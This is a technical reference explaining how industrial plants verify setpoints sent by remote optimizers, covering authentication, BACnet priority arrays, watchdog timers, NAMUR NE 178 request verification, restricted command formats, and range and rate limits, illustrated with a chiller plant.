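# On-Site Checks on Remotely Computed Setpoints in Industrial Plants

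## From a remote optimizer to plant equipment

A large plant or building runs on setpoints, which are target values such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller, the flow through a pump, or the temperature of a reactor. Traditionally, the plant's staff chose the setpoints or wrote rules that determined them. In some plants, a remote optimizer, which is software outside the plant, now computes them every few minutes and sends them over a network. Each value is only a recommendation until the plant applies it. An on-site check is any test that the plant runs on a recommendation before it reaches equipment.

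Saving energy is the usual reason to let outside software compute setpoints. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe two three-month trials by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane. At each site, a learned optimizer and Trane's existing rules ran the cooling on alternate days, and the team compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and load. The optimizer used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The developers reported these figures themselves, but they had also tuned the existing rules beforehand, which probably made the savings smaller than they would be in an average building.

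### The loop that holds a setpoint

A setpoint takes effect only through a control loop. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the loop's parts in its 2023 guide to the security of industrial control equipment. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with the setpoint and works out a correction, and an actuator such as a valve or a motor carries it out. Then the sensor measures again. If a chiller has a setpoint of 44°F and its water is leaving at 46°F, its controller makes the compressor work harder until the water leaves at 44°F. One loop can also produce the setpoint for another, and cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

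The on-site computers that run these loops make up the local control system. In a refinery or waterworks, this is often a distributed control system, in which a supervisory computer sends setpoints to many smaller controllers around the site. A single machine or production line may need only a programmable logic controller, a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives actuators directly. Buildings have a building management system, which controls heating and cooling and often lighting and door access.

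The remote optimizer sits one level above the control loops. It mostly leaves valves and motors alone and changes the loops' setpoints or how many machines should run. This makes it easy to add to an existing plant but also causes the trouble, because a loop will hold a bad setpoint as steadily as a good one.

### A water-cooled chiller plant

This reference's running example is the kind of plant in those two trials. Such a plant cools a building with two separate circuits of water. Chilled water absorbs heat from the building's air and carries it to the chiller, where the heat passes to a refrigerant in a heat exchanger called the evaporator. The chiller's compressor then moves the heat into the second circuit, the condenser water, which carries it to a cooling tower outdoors. There some of the water evaporates and the heat goes into the air. Large plants have several chillers, towers and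 pumps, partly for capacity and partly as spares.

One of the two sites gave its optimizer twelve values to choose. They included a chilled-water temperature for each of three chillers (40 to 52°F), a condenser-water flow (700 to 5,400 gallons per minute), and the number of chillers, towers and pumps in use. A typical chilled-water setpoint is near the cold end of its range. The standard test conditions in Energy Code Ace's *Mandatory Requirements for Space Conditioning*, a copy of California's rules, specify 44°F for water leaving a chiller.

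The twelve values are interdependent. Colder condenser water takes more power at the tower but saves power at the chiller, and the best balance shifts with the weather and the load. The plant's own rules, which Luo and colleagues call the Sequence of Operations, handle that balance coarsely. In the data the team examined, the rules kept the condenser-water setpoint fixed, while the optimizer varied it. The rules remain as fallback control and run the plant whenever recommendations are not in use.

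### One five-minute cycle

Every five minutes, the plant's sensors record temperatures, flows and which machines are on, and the plant sends these readings off-site. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, advises plants to push such data out rather than let outside software fetch it. An optimizer that controls anything still needs a path back into the plant, and the plant has to guard that path.

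The off-site optimizer predicts how different combinations of setpoints would affect the plant's energy use, temperatures and flows. It drops combinations that break a limit or that it predicts will break one, and usually picks the cheapest of the rest. In the two trials, it had about a minute to do this. It then sends its choice to the plant as a recommendation.

The local system then checks the value it receives. In the trials, the building management system tested whether each action was safe, and it could alter the action before passing it to the equipment. A check can end in three ways: the local system accepts the value, changes it (for example, to the nearest permitted value), or rejects it and keeps the plant on the last good setpoint or fallback control. An accepted or changed value becomes the new setpoint. The local controllers act on it, and the next set of readings shows some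 of the result.

Plant equipment responds at very different speeds. A new flow setpoint takes effect within about five minutes, but a decision to stop a chiller commits the plant for much longer, because the operators did not want chillers switching on and off more than once every two hours. The optimizer issues new setpoints every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and each decision takes a minute. Even when everything works, a setpoint about to be replaced is therefore based on measurements about six minutes old.

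### Six kinds of bad recommendation

A setpoint can be bad in very different ways, and a test that stops one kind of bad setpoint will often miss another. The chiller plant provides an example of each.

- Malformed or stale: the message has no value for condenser-water flow, or its setpoints come from readings taken an hour ago.
- Outside permitted values: a chilled-water setpoint of 35°F arrives at a plant that allows 40 to 52°F.
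- Changing too fast: the pressure setpoint for the chilled-water pumps jumps from the bottom of its range to the top in one step.
- Permitted in itself but wrong for the plant's present state: 50°F chilled water arrives on a humid afternoon, when the building needs colder water to dry its air.
- Harmful only after a delay: one of two chillers stops at two o'clock, and by three the load is more than the other can carry.
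- Within every limit but wasteful: two chillers run for a load that one could serve with less power.

Speed matters because a sudden change in pumping changes the flow through the evaporator. Trane training material hosted by ManualsOnline sets different limits on how quickly that flow may change, even for one chiller, depending on what the limit is meant to protect. The limit for holding the water temperature steady is tighter than the limit for keeping the chiller running, and the material lists protection from damage as another level.

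Whether 50°F chilled water is suitable depends on the weather. It might suit a dry October day, but on a humid afternoon it could be too warm. Another Trane training text on ManualsOnline warns that raising the chilled-water temperature too far can compromise humidity control. Combinations of values can also cause problems. If one pump has to feed three chillers, each may receive too little water, and Trane's *Minimum Evaporator Flow Rate* warns that a chiller running below its minimum flow transfers less heat and could shut itself off.

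Delayed harm is a problem for the optimizer as well as the plant. The learned model in the two trials looked only 15 minutes ahead, but stopping a chiller safely requires some confidence about the next two hours. So the developers moved that decision from the model to a set of hand-written rules.

Waste is the hardest of the six to define. In the trial data, two chillers used more power than one at a load of about 200 tons (a ton of cooling is roughly 3.5 kilowatts of heat) but less at about 800 tons, so whether a recommendation to run two is wasteful depends on the load. In PNNL's *Large Commercial Buildings*, training slides from a US national laboratory, a chiller becomes about 2% more efficient for each degree that the chilled water gets warmer. In plants with variable flow, though, warmer water requires more pumping, and according to the Trane text the extra pump energy often exceeds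 what the chiller saves. A local check that compares numbers with limits cannot determine whether a setpoint is wasteful. It would need a model of the plant's energy use, which is roughly what the optimizer is.

### Where bad recommendations come from

Faulty sensor data is probably the most common cause. In the data from their first site, the developers found missing values, sudden jumps, sensors stuck on one number and physically impossible readings. Temperature sensors also drift out of calibration over months. Automatic checks caught many such faults during live control, but people found some only by watching the optimizer closely or after the plant had already switched back to its own rules.

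Model error can be harder to spot. The first models in the project learned from data produced under the plant's own rules, which rarely varied some of the setpoints. The models therefore learned to predict energy use from the plant's condition alone, ignoring the setpoints. Their predictions scored well on the historical data but were nearly useless for choosing a setpoint, which depends on knowing what a change would do. CISA also lists model drift, in which a model loses accuracy as the plant or its production process diverges from the data used to build the model.

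Software faults and wrong units can also produce bad recommendations. The team found sensors that reported in different units from the constants in the plant's limits. Suppose an optimizer works in metric units and the plant does not. A chilled-water setpoint of 7°C arrives as 7°F, and any range limit stops it. A condenser flow of 1,000 cubic metres per hour arrives as 1,000 gallons per minute, which is less than a quarter of the intended flow but well inside the permitted range, so a range limit does not catch it.

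The last cause is a compromised remote service. CISA warns that someone could manipulate the data, the model or the software around it to produce wrong outputs or to get past safety measures. Unlike a stuck sensor, an attacker can choose values that look normal.

### Why check again inside the plant

A well-designed remote optimizer applies limits to its setpoints before sending them, and the plant can check them again on site. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes this deliberate redundancy in Google's data centres, where limits are applied first in the cloud and again by the local control system. The argument for the second check is that it uses different code and fresher data, and has a different owner.

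The optimizer in the two trials had two kinds of limits. Limits on the setpoints themselves were certain to hold, because the software could discard any candidate outside them. Limits on what would happen in the plant, such as a maximum water temperature, held only if the model's predictions were right. Even the setpoint limits depend on the software working and on someone entering them correctly, and the developers say that writing the limits down is error-prone. A separate program in the plant does not share the optimizer's bugs, but it will repeat any mistakes in the list of limits if an engineer copies the same list into both programs.

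The local control system has the advantage of fresher data. If a chiller shuts down thirty seconds after the readings leave the site, the local system already has the new status, while the optimizer still calculates as if the chiller were running. The local system may also have more data, since the optimizer's model used 50 of the 176 measurements available to it.

The optimizer often belongs to someone outside the plant. ASHE's *Chilled Water Plant Optimization* (2022), guidance from an association of hospital engineers, points readers to outside companies whose software works with existing equipment. Such software can change without any action by plant staff. The model in the two trials retrained every day on the latest data, so it differed slightly from one day to the next. Limits set inside the plant change only when the plant's own staff change them. Gamble and Gao give the operators'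 control over these limits as a reason for the second check.

Shared sensors leave a large gap in the on-site check's independence. If the check and the optimizer both read the same drifting thermometer, both can be wrong together, even though they run different code. An on-site check can also reject a sound setpoint. At one point the thermometers inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The optimizer learned to allow for this and set the chillers to 47°F, which gave 45°F in the main pipe. An on-site rule that held chiller setpoints to 45°F would have rejected this good recommendation. But if a technician had recalibrated the chillers' thermometers that morning, the same 47°F setpoint would have put the supply 2°F over its limit, and the rule would have been right to reject it.

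### What the safety instrumented system does

Where a process can injure people or cause a major release, many plants have another layer, the safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic and final devices, such as shut-off valves, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set threshold. NIST says these systems are used mainly in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities. The closest equivalent in the chiller plant is the chiller's own protective shutdown, or trip. Trane's *Low evaporator temperature RTHC RTHD*, a support note for two chiller models, lists rapidly varying water flow among the things to check after such a trip.

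An on-site check evaluates a requested setpoint before the equipment acts on it. The safety instrumented system responds to the condition of the process, whether or not the optimizer caused it. A trip may save the chiller but leave the building without cooling, so a plant has good reason to stop a bad setpoint well before it causes a trip.

However good the check is, it cannot replace the safety system. It usually runs in the same local control system as the loops it protects, so one fault can disable both, and safety engineers give ordinary controls only limited credit for reducing risk. A safety instrumented system is often fully separate so that it keeps working if the ordinary controls fail. Some newer designs combine control and safety functions in one product or let the two exchange data. The safety part must still meet IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems, but a plant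 with a combined design has to examine more carefully where outside recommendations enter and what else they could reach.

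## Checking the sender, age and form of a request

A recommended setpoint reaches the plant in a message called a request. The local control system can reject many bad requests without a model of the process. It can check who sent the request, whether that sender may change this setpoint, how old the request is and whether any part is missing. These checks take little computation and stop most malformed and stale recommendations. They cannot catch an unsuitable setpoint, such as 50°F chilled water on a humid afternoon, if an authorized sender requests it on time and in the right form.

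### Permission to write

Authentication establishes who sent a request. In *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System*, Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026) describe a gatekeeper they built for a laboratory plant made of interchangeable modules. The gatekeeper authenticates the sender in two ways. The connecting software presents a digital certificate, which works only with a matching secret key, and the person or program making the request supplies a name and password.

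Authorization then limits what that sender can change. The laboratory's list pairs each role with a module and a kind of change. An administrator may change motor speeds and flow rates on both modules, while an operator of module HC10 may change only that module's flow rate. When one of these operators requested a change outside her role, the gatekeeper refused it. A similar list for the chiller plant would include only the optimizer's twelve values, which would exclude settings such as the thresholds at which a chiller trips.

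Equipment may have its own list of values that other devices can write. *Priority assignment*, a chapter of a chiller's communication manual, separates setpoints, which other devices can write, from configuration and status values, which they can only read. If another device writes to a read-only value, the chiller's software restores the previous value.

A certificate doesn't help once an attacker controls the optimizer, because the attacker then also has the secret key. The permission list still limits how much a hijacked optimizer can affect. The laboratory design exempts an optimizer that runs on the gatekeeper's own hardware from authentication, on the grounds that only the system's manager can install software there. Anyone who adopts that design has to guard the installation process as carefully as the network connection.

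### Several writers, one setpoint

Permission to write a setpoint does not guarantee that the value takes effect. A schedule, an operator and a service technician may all command the same point. BACnet, a communication standard for building management systems, settles such conflicts with a priority array of sixteen numbered slots attached to the point. As OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* explains, slot 1 has the highest priority and slot 16 the lowest, and the value in the highest-priority filled slot takes effect. If every slot is empty, the point uses a stored default. Slot 1 is for manual life-safety commands, and *Priority Mapping*, a help page for a building control system, assigns slot 8 to the manual operator. A writer gives up its slot by writing NULL, the code for "no value", as Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* describes.

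Suppose the chilled-water setpoint defaults to 44°F and the optimizer uses slot 14. At noon the optimizer writes 47°F, and the chiller runs to that setpoint. Ten minutes later an operator finds the building too humid and writes 43°F in slot 8, which overrides slot 14. The optimizer keeps writing to slot 14 every five minutes, each value replacing the last, but none takes effect while slot 8 holds a value. When the operator releases slot 8 at three o'clock, whatever value slot 14 then holds takes effect at once.

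That last step can go wrong if the link to the optimizer has failed. If it failed at one o'clock, slot 14 still holds the value from then, and the chiller starts following a two-hour-old recommendation. The priority array ranks the writers but does not track the age of their values, so another program in the plant has to clear slot 14 when the optimizer's messages stop.

An operator can also forget to release slot 8, which keeps the optimizer's setpoints from taking effect while the override lasts. Software Toolbox's *How to handle when a BACnet object Present Value Does Not Change* describes the symptom, in which the new value appears in the priority array but the point's actual value stays the same. An optimizer that does not read the setpoint back may learn incorrectly by treating the unchanged plant as the result of its recommendation.

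Choosing the optimizer's slot takes some thought because the defaults are unhelpful. Beckhoff notes that a write with no stated priority counts as 16. Schneider Electric (2020) also gives 16 as its building software's default for writing a BACnet object's value, and says integrators may need a different number when they connect another company's network. If the optimizer writes at 16, a value in any other slot overrides its setpoint. At 8, it shares a slot with the operator, and the later write replaces the earlier one. Giving the optimizer its own slot between 8 and 16 avoids both problems.

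Not every point has an array. According to Software Toolbox, BACnet's output points always have one, but its general-purpose value points have one only if the manufacturer included it. On a writable point without an array, each write replaces the previous one. The chiller manual lists its setpoints separately from its "commandable" points, the BACnet term for those with an array, which suggests that its setpoints may lack this protection. If so, the optimizer's next message would overwrite an operator's 43°F within five minutes.

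### Old and repeated requests

A timestamp lets the plant reject a request that is too old, provided that the sender's clock and the plant's clock agree. But an optimizer can compute a new request from readings that the plant sent an hour earlier. The plant can detect this only if the message includes the time of those readings as well as the time the request was created.

A gatekeeper can also record when a request was created without checking how old it is. Zhao and colleagues give an example of a valid request with a creation time of exactly 19:00:00, which their gatekeeper acknowledged at 19:13:28. Operators triggered the test requests by hand, so someone may have typed in a round figure. But the sample rules don't test age, so a request that really was thirteen minutes old would have passed them. The chiller plant's optimizer would have issued two newer recommendations in that time.

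Sequence numbers let the plant reject repeated and out-of-order requests. The sender numbers its requests, and the plant accepts a request only if its number is higher than the last one accepted. If request 103 arrives before request 102, the plant applies 103 and discards 102. Under the same rule, the plant rejects a genuine request that an attacker has recorded and sent again. Staff can also tell from a gap in the numbers that a request went missing.

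Repeated requests do the most damage when they specify a relative change. If the condenser-water flow is 2,000 gallons per minute, a request to raise it by 30% brings it to 2,600. If a network fault delivers that request twice and the plant applies both copies, the flow rises to 3,380, which is still well within the permitted range. A request to set the flow to 2,600 would do no harm if the plant applied it twice.

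A request can also become outdated inside the plant. The laboratory gatekeeper keeps approved requests in a queue on disk so that they survive a power cut. This makes sense for a one-off change to a production recipe. If an optimizer replaces its setpoints every five minutes, however, losing a request would often be safer than carrying it out after the power returns. A plant with such a queue should therefore check the age of each request as it leaves the queue, even if it already checked the age on arrival.

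### When the messages stop

Timestamps and sequence numbers apply only to messages that arrive, so a watchdog timer covers the case where none does. Each valid message restarts the timer, and if the timer runs out, the plant stops using the remote value.

In Foundation Fieldbus, a digital network for instruments and controllers in process plants, each control loop runs in a function block, a small standard program inside a device. Endress+Hauser's *ControlCare Application Designer* (2010) describes the block's modes. In automatic mode, the block uses a local setpoint, which an operator can change. In remote-cascade mode, it uses a setpoint that an outside application writes to an input called RCAS_IN, along with a status such as good or bad.

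The device stores a time limit called SHED_RCAS. If no new value arrives within that limit, or a value arrives with a bad status, the block leaves remote-cascade mode, which engineers call shedding. An engineer chooses beforehand whether the block sheds to automatic mode, manual mode (in which a person sets the valve or motor directly), its previous mode, or the next suitable mode in a fixed order. For each option, the engineer also chooses whether the block returns to remote control by itself. If it does, the outside application must first complete an initialization exchange with the block so that the setpoint does not jump. Otherwise, remote control stays off until someone selects it again.

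The time limit has to suit how often the sender transmits. With a recommendation every five minutes, a limit of four minutes would make the block shed in every cycle. A limit of eleven minutes would tolerate one lost message, but if the optimizer failed permanently, its last setpoint would stay in force for eleven minutes and would by then be based on readings about twelve minutes old. Honeywell states in a manual for one of its instruments that every function block in the device uses the same limit. If such a device receives one setpoint every ten seconds and another every five minutes, the limit for both has to be long enough for the slower one.

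Automatic mode is only a partial fallback. The mode change is meant to be smooth, so the loop normally keeps its current setpoint, which may be the last remote one. If the setpoint should be 44°F whenever the optimizer stops sending setpoints, the plant needs a rule that writes that value.

A watchdog also cannot detect that the optimizer's calculation has crashed if its communication software keeps sending the last answer, because every message still arrives on time. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, addresses a wider set of failures in its recommendation NE 194 for outside control applications. NAMUR's summary lists a watchdog, defined steps for switching the application on and off, fallback logic, and validity checks on limits, rates of change and "freeze times". A freeze time is presumably the longest that a value may stay unchanged. In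 steady weather, the best setpoint may stay the same for an hour, and a freeze check would then wrongly reject it. A counter that goes up only when the optimizer finishes a new calculation would distinguish this case from a crash.

### Verification of Request

NAMUR combined many of these checks into one procedure, Verification of Request, and published it in 2025 as recommendation NE 178. It is part of a wider design in which plant data leaves through a one-way channel and anything coming back must pass the procedure. Zhao and colleagues implemented all of it and count six steps. One of their test requests, to set a stirring motor in module HC10 to 700 revolutions per minute, shows what each step does.

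1. **Authentication and authorization.** The gatekeeper checks the sender's certificate, name and password, and then checks whether the sender's role covers motor speed on HC10.
2. **Request verification.** The gatekeeper evaluates a list of Boolean expressions, which are statements that can only be true or false. The sample list requires a description, a positive priority number, at least one named parameter and a requested change. One false result is enough to reject the request.
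3. **Mapping.** The request names a kind of change, "motor speed configuration", and the gatekeeper looks this up in the plant's own tables. The entry gives the control point to write, the unit and a limit of 2,000 revolutions per minute. If the tables have no such entry, the gatekeeper rejects the request.
4. **Propagation.** The request waits in a queue, in order of priority.
5. **Acceptance.** The gatekeeper reads the plant's status. The sample rules require that key staff are present and that the equipment is available, idle and free of warnings.
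6. **Mapping verification.** The gatekeeper works out the final value for each control point, which for a relative change means starting from the current reading. It compares the results with the limits from step 3 and passes them on for writing.

The plant owner writes the Boolean expressions in step 2, so what they catch depends on the owner. The four in the sample check only that the request contains a change, and they would pass 700, 70,000 or the word "fast". Step 6 is the first to test the value itself, and the sample rule there has an upper limit but no lower one.

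Mapping also improves security because the sender never addresses a control point directly. The sender can request only the kinds of change that the plant has defined in advance, and it needs no information about how the plant's controls are arranged. The mapping tables therefore serve as a second permission list that covers actions.

A single request may change several control points, and under NE 178 the gatekeeper approves all the changes or none of them. One sample entry adjusts the pumps for two ingredients in a fixed ratio. If the gatekeeper approved only the first change, the mixture would be wrong even though each pump was within its limits.

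Every step produces feedback for the sender and an entry in a log. Valve World Expo's summary of NE 178 says that the feedback should report progress without revealing internal information about the plant. The laboratory system seems to fall short of this. When it refused a request at step 5, it told the sender that key personnel were not present, which could help an attacker with a stolen password. The system should record that detail in the log, but it could tell the sender only that the request was "not accepted".

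Zhao and colleagues tested one valid case and seven invalid ones, and the system handled all eight as intended. Each invalid case tested a particular refusal; six were bad requests and one was an empty queue. The tests show that the logic works on examples designed for it, but they don't measure how often the procedure would catch a real optimizer's bad recommendations. The team had not yet connected a cloud service.

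Industry has moved slowly on these checks. Yokogawa's *Verification of Request* describes three demonstrations at industry events in 2017 and 2018, in which the gatekeeper passed only encrypted values within a set range from registered applications. These values were shown on the operators' screens only as advice, and the company reported no commercial use of the complete arrangement at the time. Zhao and colleagues mention proprietary products from ABB and Emerson but write that industry has not yet fully implemented the NE 178 procedure. Weber, in *The next consistent step for NOA*, argues that moving from test systems to products that work together requires a common specification and certification. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, the trade body that took on this work, was still recruiting for a new working group in December 2025, according to its *Call for Experts* (2025).

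### The water-tank demonstration

In *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, Pakala and Diedrich applied the procedure to a much simpler plant, a single water tank with an inlet valve, an outlet valve and a level sensor. They worked from a draft of NE 178 and a 2022 article by Iatrou, Hoppe and Erni. When the water level comes within one unit of its maximum, the local controller closes the inlet and opens the outlet. It does the reverse when the level comes within one unit of its minimum.

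An outside application may make only two requests, to open the inlet valve or to close it. In the demonstration, it requests closure because of a problem elsewhere. The request carries an identifier, a plain description, a priority, an expected impact and a creation time. A first server checks the sender and translates the description into a change to a particular valve. A second server, closer to the equipment, finds the control point for that valve and accepts the request without further conditions because the tank needs no staff on hand.

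The last step compares the request with the water level. Because the supply might stay off permanently, Pakala and Diedrich require the tank to be above the midpoint between its minimum and maximum. If the minimum is 10 units and the maximum is 90, the midpoint is 50. At a level of 62, the second server closes the valve and reports success. At 41, it refuses the request and reports that mapping verification failed. The first server passes a suitable message back to the application, which never communicates with the second server directly.

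When the second server carries out the request in this example, it closes both valves, one after the other, and the demonstration assumes that both writes succeed. If the inlet closed but the outlet then failed to respond, the tank could drain with no supply. Approving the changes in a request together does not guarantee that the equipment will make them all. The server would also have to read both valves afterwards and have a safe response ready if only one had moved.

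The description also gives no order of priority between the two servers and the local controller, a problem that BACnet's priority array is designed to solve. If the request arrived when the level was 89, the second server would close both valves. Under the published rules, however, the controller opens the outlet at 89, so it would reopen that valve at the next reading, let the tank drain to 11 and then open the inlet, undoing the request.

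### A format that can express only safe settings

In *Abstraction for Safe Closed-Loop Control by Cloud Systems in Mining*, Andrew Ginter of Waterfall Security prefers to restrict the language of requests so that a dangerous one cannot be written. His example is a mine where cloud software chooses the processing settings for each load of ore. His proposal uses two one-way gateways, a product his employer sells, which let data through in a single direction. One carries data out of the site, and an independent one carries instructions in.

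Three machines in the example have different limits. The crusher has three safe speeds, so the format allows "low", "medium" and "high". The electrostatic separator has a maximum safe voltage, above which its insulation may fail and start a fire, so the format allows 0 to 100 percent of that maximum. The centrifuge vibrates dangerously at certain speeds, so engineers pick ten safe ones and the format allows "off" or a number from 1 to 10. A syntax checker outside the gateway rejects anything else. A second checker inside repeats the test and treats any failure as a probable attack, since the first checker should have caught it. A system on site translates the words and numbers into machine settings only after a request passes both checks.

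The usual alternative is for the cloud to send hundreds or thousands of raw controller values and for a program on site to try to work out whether they are safe together. Ginter considers such programs very hard to design, because they are easy to confuse and unlikely to cover every unsafe condition. This is a good point regardless of what his employer sells, because an engineer can read through and check a short list of permitted settings, which would be hard to do with a program that evaluates a thousand interacting numbers.

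Sending the chiller plant's condenser flow as a percentage of the permitted range would also prevent confusion between cubic metres per hour and gallons per minute, because a percentage has no unit. However, a restricted format limits which flows can be requested. If it offered only ten flows between 700 and 5,400 gallons per minute, they would be about 520 gallons per minute apart, and the best flow would often fall between two of them.

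Ginter concludes that a hijacked cloud service can at worst choose an unprofitable setting, which the mine will eventually notice and can insure against. This is true only if every setting the format allows is safe in every state of the plant and in any order. The water tank does not meet this condition. Its format allows only two requests, but one of them, closing the inlet, is acceptable at a level of 62 and unacceptable at 41.

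The order of settings also matters in the mine. Suppose the centrifuge's dangerous speed lies between settings 6 and 7. Every change between them takes the machine through that speed. A single quick pass probably does no harm, but an attacker could alternate between 6 and 7 every few seconds and keep the machine close to the speed that the format was supposed to rule out. Both syntax checkers would pass every message. Ginter himself notes that part of one load may still be in process when the next begins, so a setting that suits the new ore could reach machinery that still contains the old.

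Checking every case in advance soon becomes impractical. If the voltage is set in whole percentages, the three machines have 3 × 101 × 11, or 3,333, combinations of settings, which a team could plausibly review in groups. But there are about 11 million possible changes from one combination to another, even without accounting for what is in the machines at the time.

An even coarser format would solve part of the problem. The cloud could name a complete operating mode, such as one for hard ore, and leave the local control system to move between modes in a tested sequence with a minimum time in each. That would defeat the 6, 7, 6, 7 attack, but it would not help with the tank, because whether it is safe to close the valve depends on the current level, which has to be measured.

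## Range limits and rate limits

A request with a valid sender, a recent timestamp and every field filled in can still contain a bad setpoint. The simplest checks are a range limit, which bounds the setpoint, and a rate limit, which bounds how fast it may change. A restricted command format like the mine's builds the range limit into the message, but a plant that accepts ordinary numbers has to apply both limits itself.

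### The two formulas

A range limit replaces a value outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted value, which engineers call clamping:

target = min(high, max(low, request))

The inner part raises a request that is too low, and the outer part lowers one that is too high. A rate limit then moves the setpoint toward the target by no more than a fixed amount in each interval:

new setpoint = last setpoint + min(up, max(−down, target − last setpoint))

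Here "up" and "down" are the largest rise and fall allowed per interval.

Suppose the chilled-water setpoint is 44°F, the permitted range is 42 to 50°F, and the setpoint may change by at most 0.5°F every five minutes. A request for 47°F is within the range, so it becomes the target. The setpoint reaches 44.5°F after five minutes, 45°F after ten and 47°F after thirty.

Suppose the optimizer gets stuck and sends 50°F in every message. Each request is within the range, so the rate limit only slows the setpoint's rise to 50°F, which takes an hour. If the building's air becomes too humid above 47°F, the staff have half an hour to notice the fault before it does harm. If the setpoint was already 46.5°F when the fault began, they have five minutes.

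The "last setpoint" in the formula has to be the value the plant last applied. If the plant compared each request with the previous request instead, the stuck optimizer would get past the limit on its second message. The plant would cut the first request for 50°F from a 6°F jump to a 0.5°F change. The second request would match the first, so the plant would apply 50°F at once.

A rate limit also slows recovery. When an operator finds the setpoint at 50°F and requests 44°F, the same limit makes the return take another hour. Separate limits for each direction help. If the setpoint may fall by 2°F every five minutes, it returns to 44°F in fifteen minutes.

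### The limits in one controller

Rockwell Automation's *Process Proportional + Integral + Derivative (PPID)* documents a ready-made control loop for the company's process controllers. The loop first clamps the requested setpoint and stores the result as Val_SPSet. It then applies the rate limits and stores that result as Val_SP, the value it uses. The engineer's screen in Rockwell Automation's *PPID setpoint source and clamping limits* shows both values, as the target and the current setpoint. In the example above, they would be 47°F and 44.5°F after five minutes.

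The loop has separate rate limits for increases and decreases. Engineers enter both in units per second, according to Rockwell Automation's *PPID clamping, rate of change, and scaling limits*, so a limit of 0.5°F per five minutes is entered as about 0.0017. An engineer who typed 0.5 by mistake would let the setpoint rise from 44 to 50°F in twelve seconds.

The default limits give a chilled-water loop almost no protection. The default range is 0 to 100, and the default rate limit is zero, which means the rate is not limited. Someone has to enter suitable limits for each loop.

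The loop can also pause a ramp when the measured value falls too far behind the setpoint. Suppose an engineer sets the largest allowed gap to 1°F and an operator lowers the setpoint from 48°F to 42°F, but the chiller can't get the water below 46°F. The ramp then stops at about 45°F. Pausing the ramp would not help with the stuck optimizer, because a chiller can easily let its water warm up.

The standard alarms would not catch the stuck optimizer either. The loop has ready-made alarms for failures, for interlock trips (when a protective rule overrides the loop) and for a large gap between the measurement and the setpoint. As the setpoint rises slowly to 50°F, the water temperature follows it closely, so the gap stays small. The loop sets a status flag while it is clamping or ramping, but an engineer has to build an alarm from it. An alarm for a setpoint that has moved in the same direction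 for twenty minutes would catch the stuck optimizer at 46°F.

### Remote setpoints that escape the limits

Setpoint limits that apply to an operator's entry may not apply to an optimizer's. In the Foundation Fieldbus blocks described in the previous section, a block accepts a remote setpoint in remote-cascade (RCas) mode. NI's *Fieldbus Parameters (in alphabetical order)* lists an option called "Obey SP Limits if Cas or RCas", which keeps the setpoint within its range even when it comes from outside the block. Judging by the name, a remote setpoint can go beyond the range when the option is off.

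Rate limits are even less certain. In a flowmeter manual, Rosemount describes them for automatic mode, in which an operator enters the setpoint. Rockwell Automation's *PLC-5 Fieldbus Solutions for Integrated Architecture User Manual* (2002) also defines the downward ramp rate for automatic mode. An engineer therefore can't safely assume that these limits cover remote-cascade mode.

Fieldbus also has a remote-output mode, in which the outside application sets the block's output directly. NI notes that on a block that drives a valve or other device, this mode bypasses both the range limit and the rate limit. Each block has a list of permitted modes, so a plant can allow remote cascade but not remote output. The surest way to test the limits is to send an out-of-range value and a large jump during commissioning, with the equipment in a safe condition, and read back the values the loop uses.

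### Where limits come from

Equipment ratings, such as a chiller's minimum flow, set the outermost limits. The setpoint limit has to be stricter than the rating because the process overshoots. If a chiller trips when its water falls to 38°F, and the water can dip 2°F below the setpoint when the load drops suddenly, a lower limit of 40°F leaves no margin.

Refineries and chemical plants also set limits, called integrity operating windows, to control slow damage such as corrosion. The American Petroleum Institute publishes a recommended practice for them, RP 584. In *Implementing an ‘Integrity Operating Window’ Program*, Davis describes how a team of engineers works out how each process condition could damage the equipment, ranks the possible failures by likelihood and consequence, and sets limits on measurements such as temperature, pressure and acidity. The team later reviews whether the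 limits work and whether they cause needless alarms.

RP 584 has three levels of limit. Beyond a critical limit, equipment deteriorates quickly, typically within hours to days according to Inspectioneering's *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (2020). Beyond a standard limit, the damage takes weeks to months. Informational limits help specialists track long-term wear. Davis gives very low pH as an example for critical limits, because acid can eat through equipment quickly. The example for standard limits is an overheated furnace tube.

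A critical limit converts easily into a range limit, but a standard limit also depends on time. Two hours above it may do little harm, while six weeks at the same temperature could ruin the tube. A plant can clamp the setpoint at the standard limit, which is simple but loses some production, or it can count the hours spent above the limit and start clamping when they reach an agreed total.

Staying inside the window doesn't guarantee a low rate of damage. Inspectioneering says only that damage there should be predictable. This matters more with an optimizer, because the cheapest setpoint is often at a limit. The optimizer in the DeepMind and Trane trials sometimes aimed for the 45°F limit on the main supply water, which an operator might have reached a few times a year. Engineers should therefore assume, when they choose a limit, that the plant will run there all day.

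Operating history is the third source. If a plant has run at 48°F through several summers without complaints, 48°F is probably acceptable. But operating history gives no evidence about values that nobody tried. The old rules in those trials kept the condenser-water setpoint fixed, so a range based only on past values would have allowed the optimizer only one value. A plant in this position can start with a narrow range and widen it in small steps while staff watch the results.

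### Limits that move with conditions

A fixed range has to be acceptable in all weather, which makes it too loose on some days and too tight on others. The alternative is to calculate the limit from current measurements. Luo and colleagues give an example from the trials, an upper bound on a measured temperature t₁:

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁) ÷ (h₂ − l₂) × (o₁ − l₂))))

The other letters are a mixture of measurements and values chosen by the facility manager. The paper doesn't define them one by one, but the formula resembles a common rule that calls for colder water as the weather gets hotter. On that reading, o₁ is the outdoor temperature. The innermost expression is a straight line from l₁ when it is cool outside (l₂) to h₁ when it is hot (h₂), and the inner min and max keep the result between l₁ and h₁. The formula then adds a tolerance of three degrees, and h₃ is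 a ceiling that applies in any weather.

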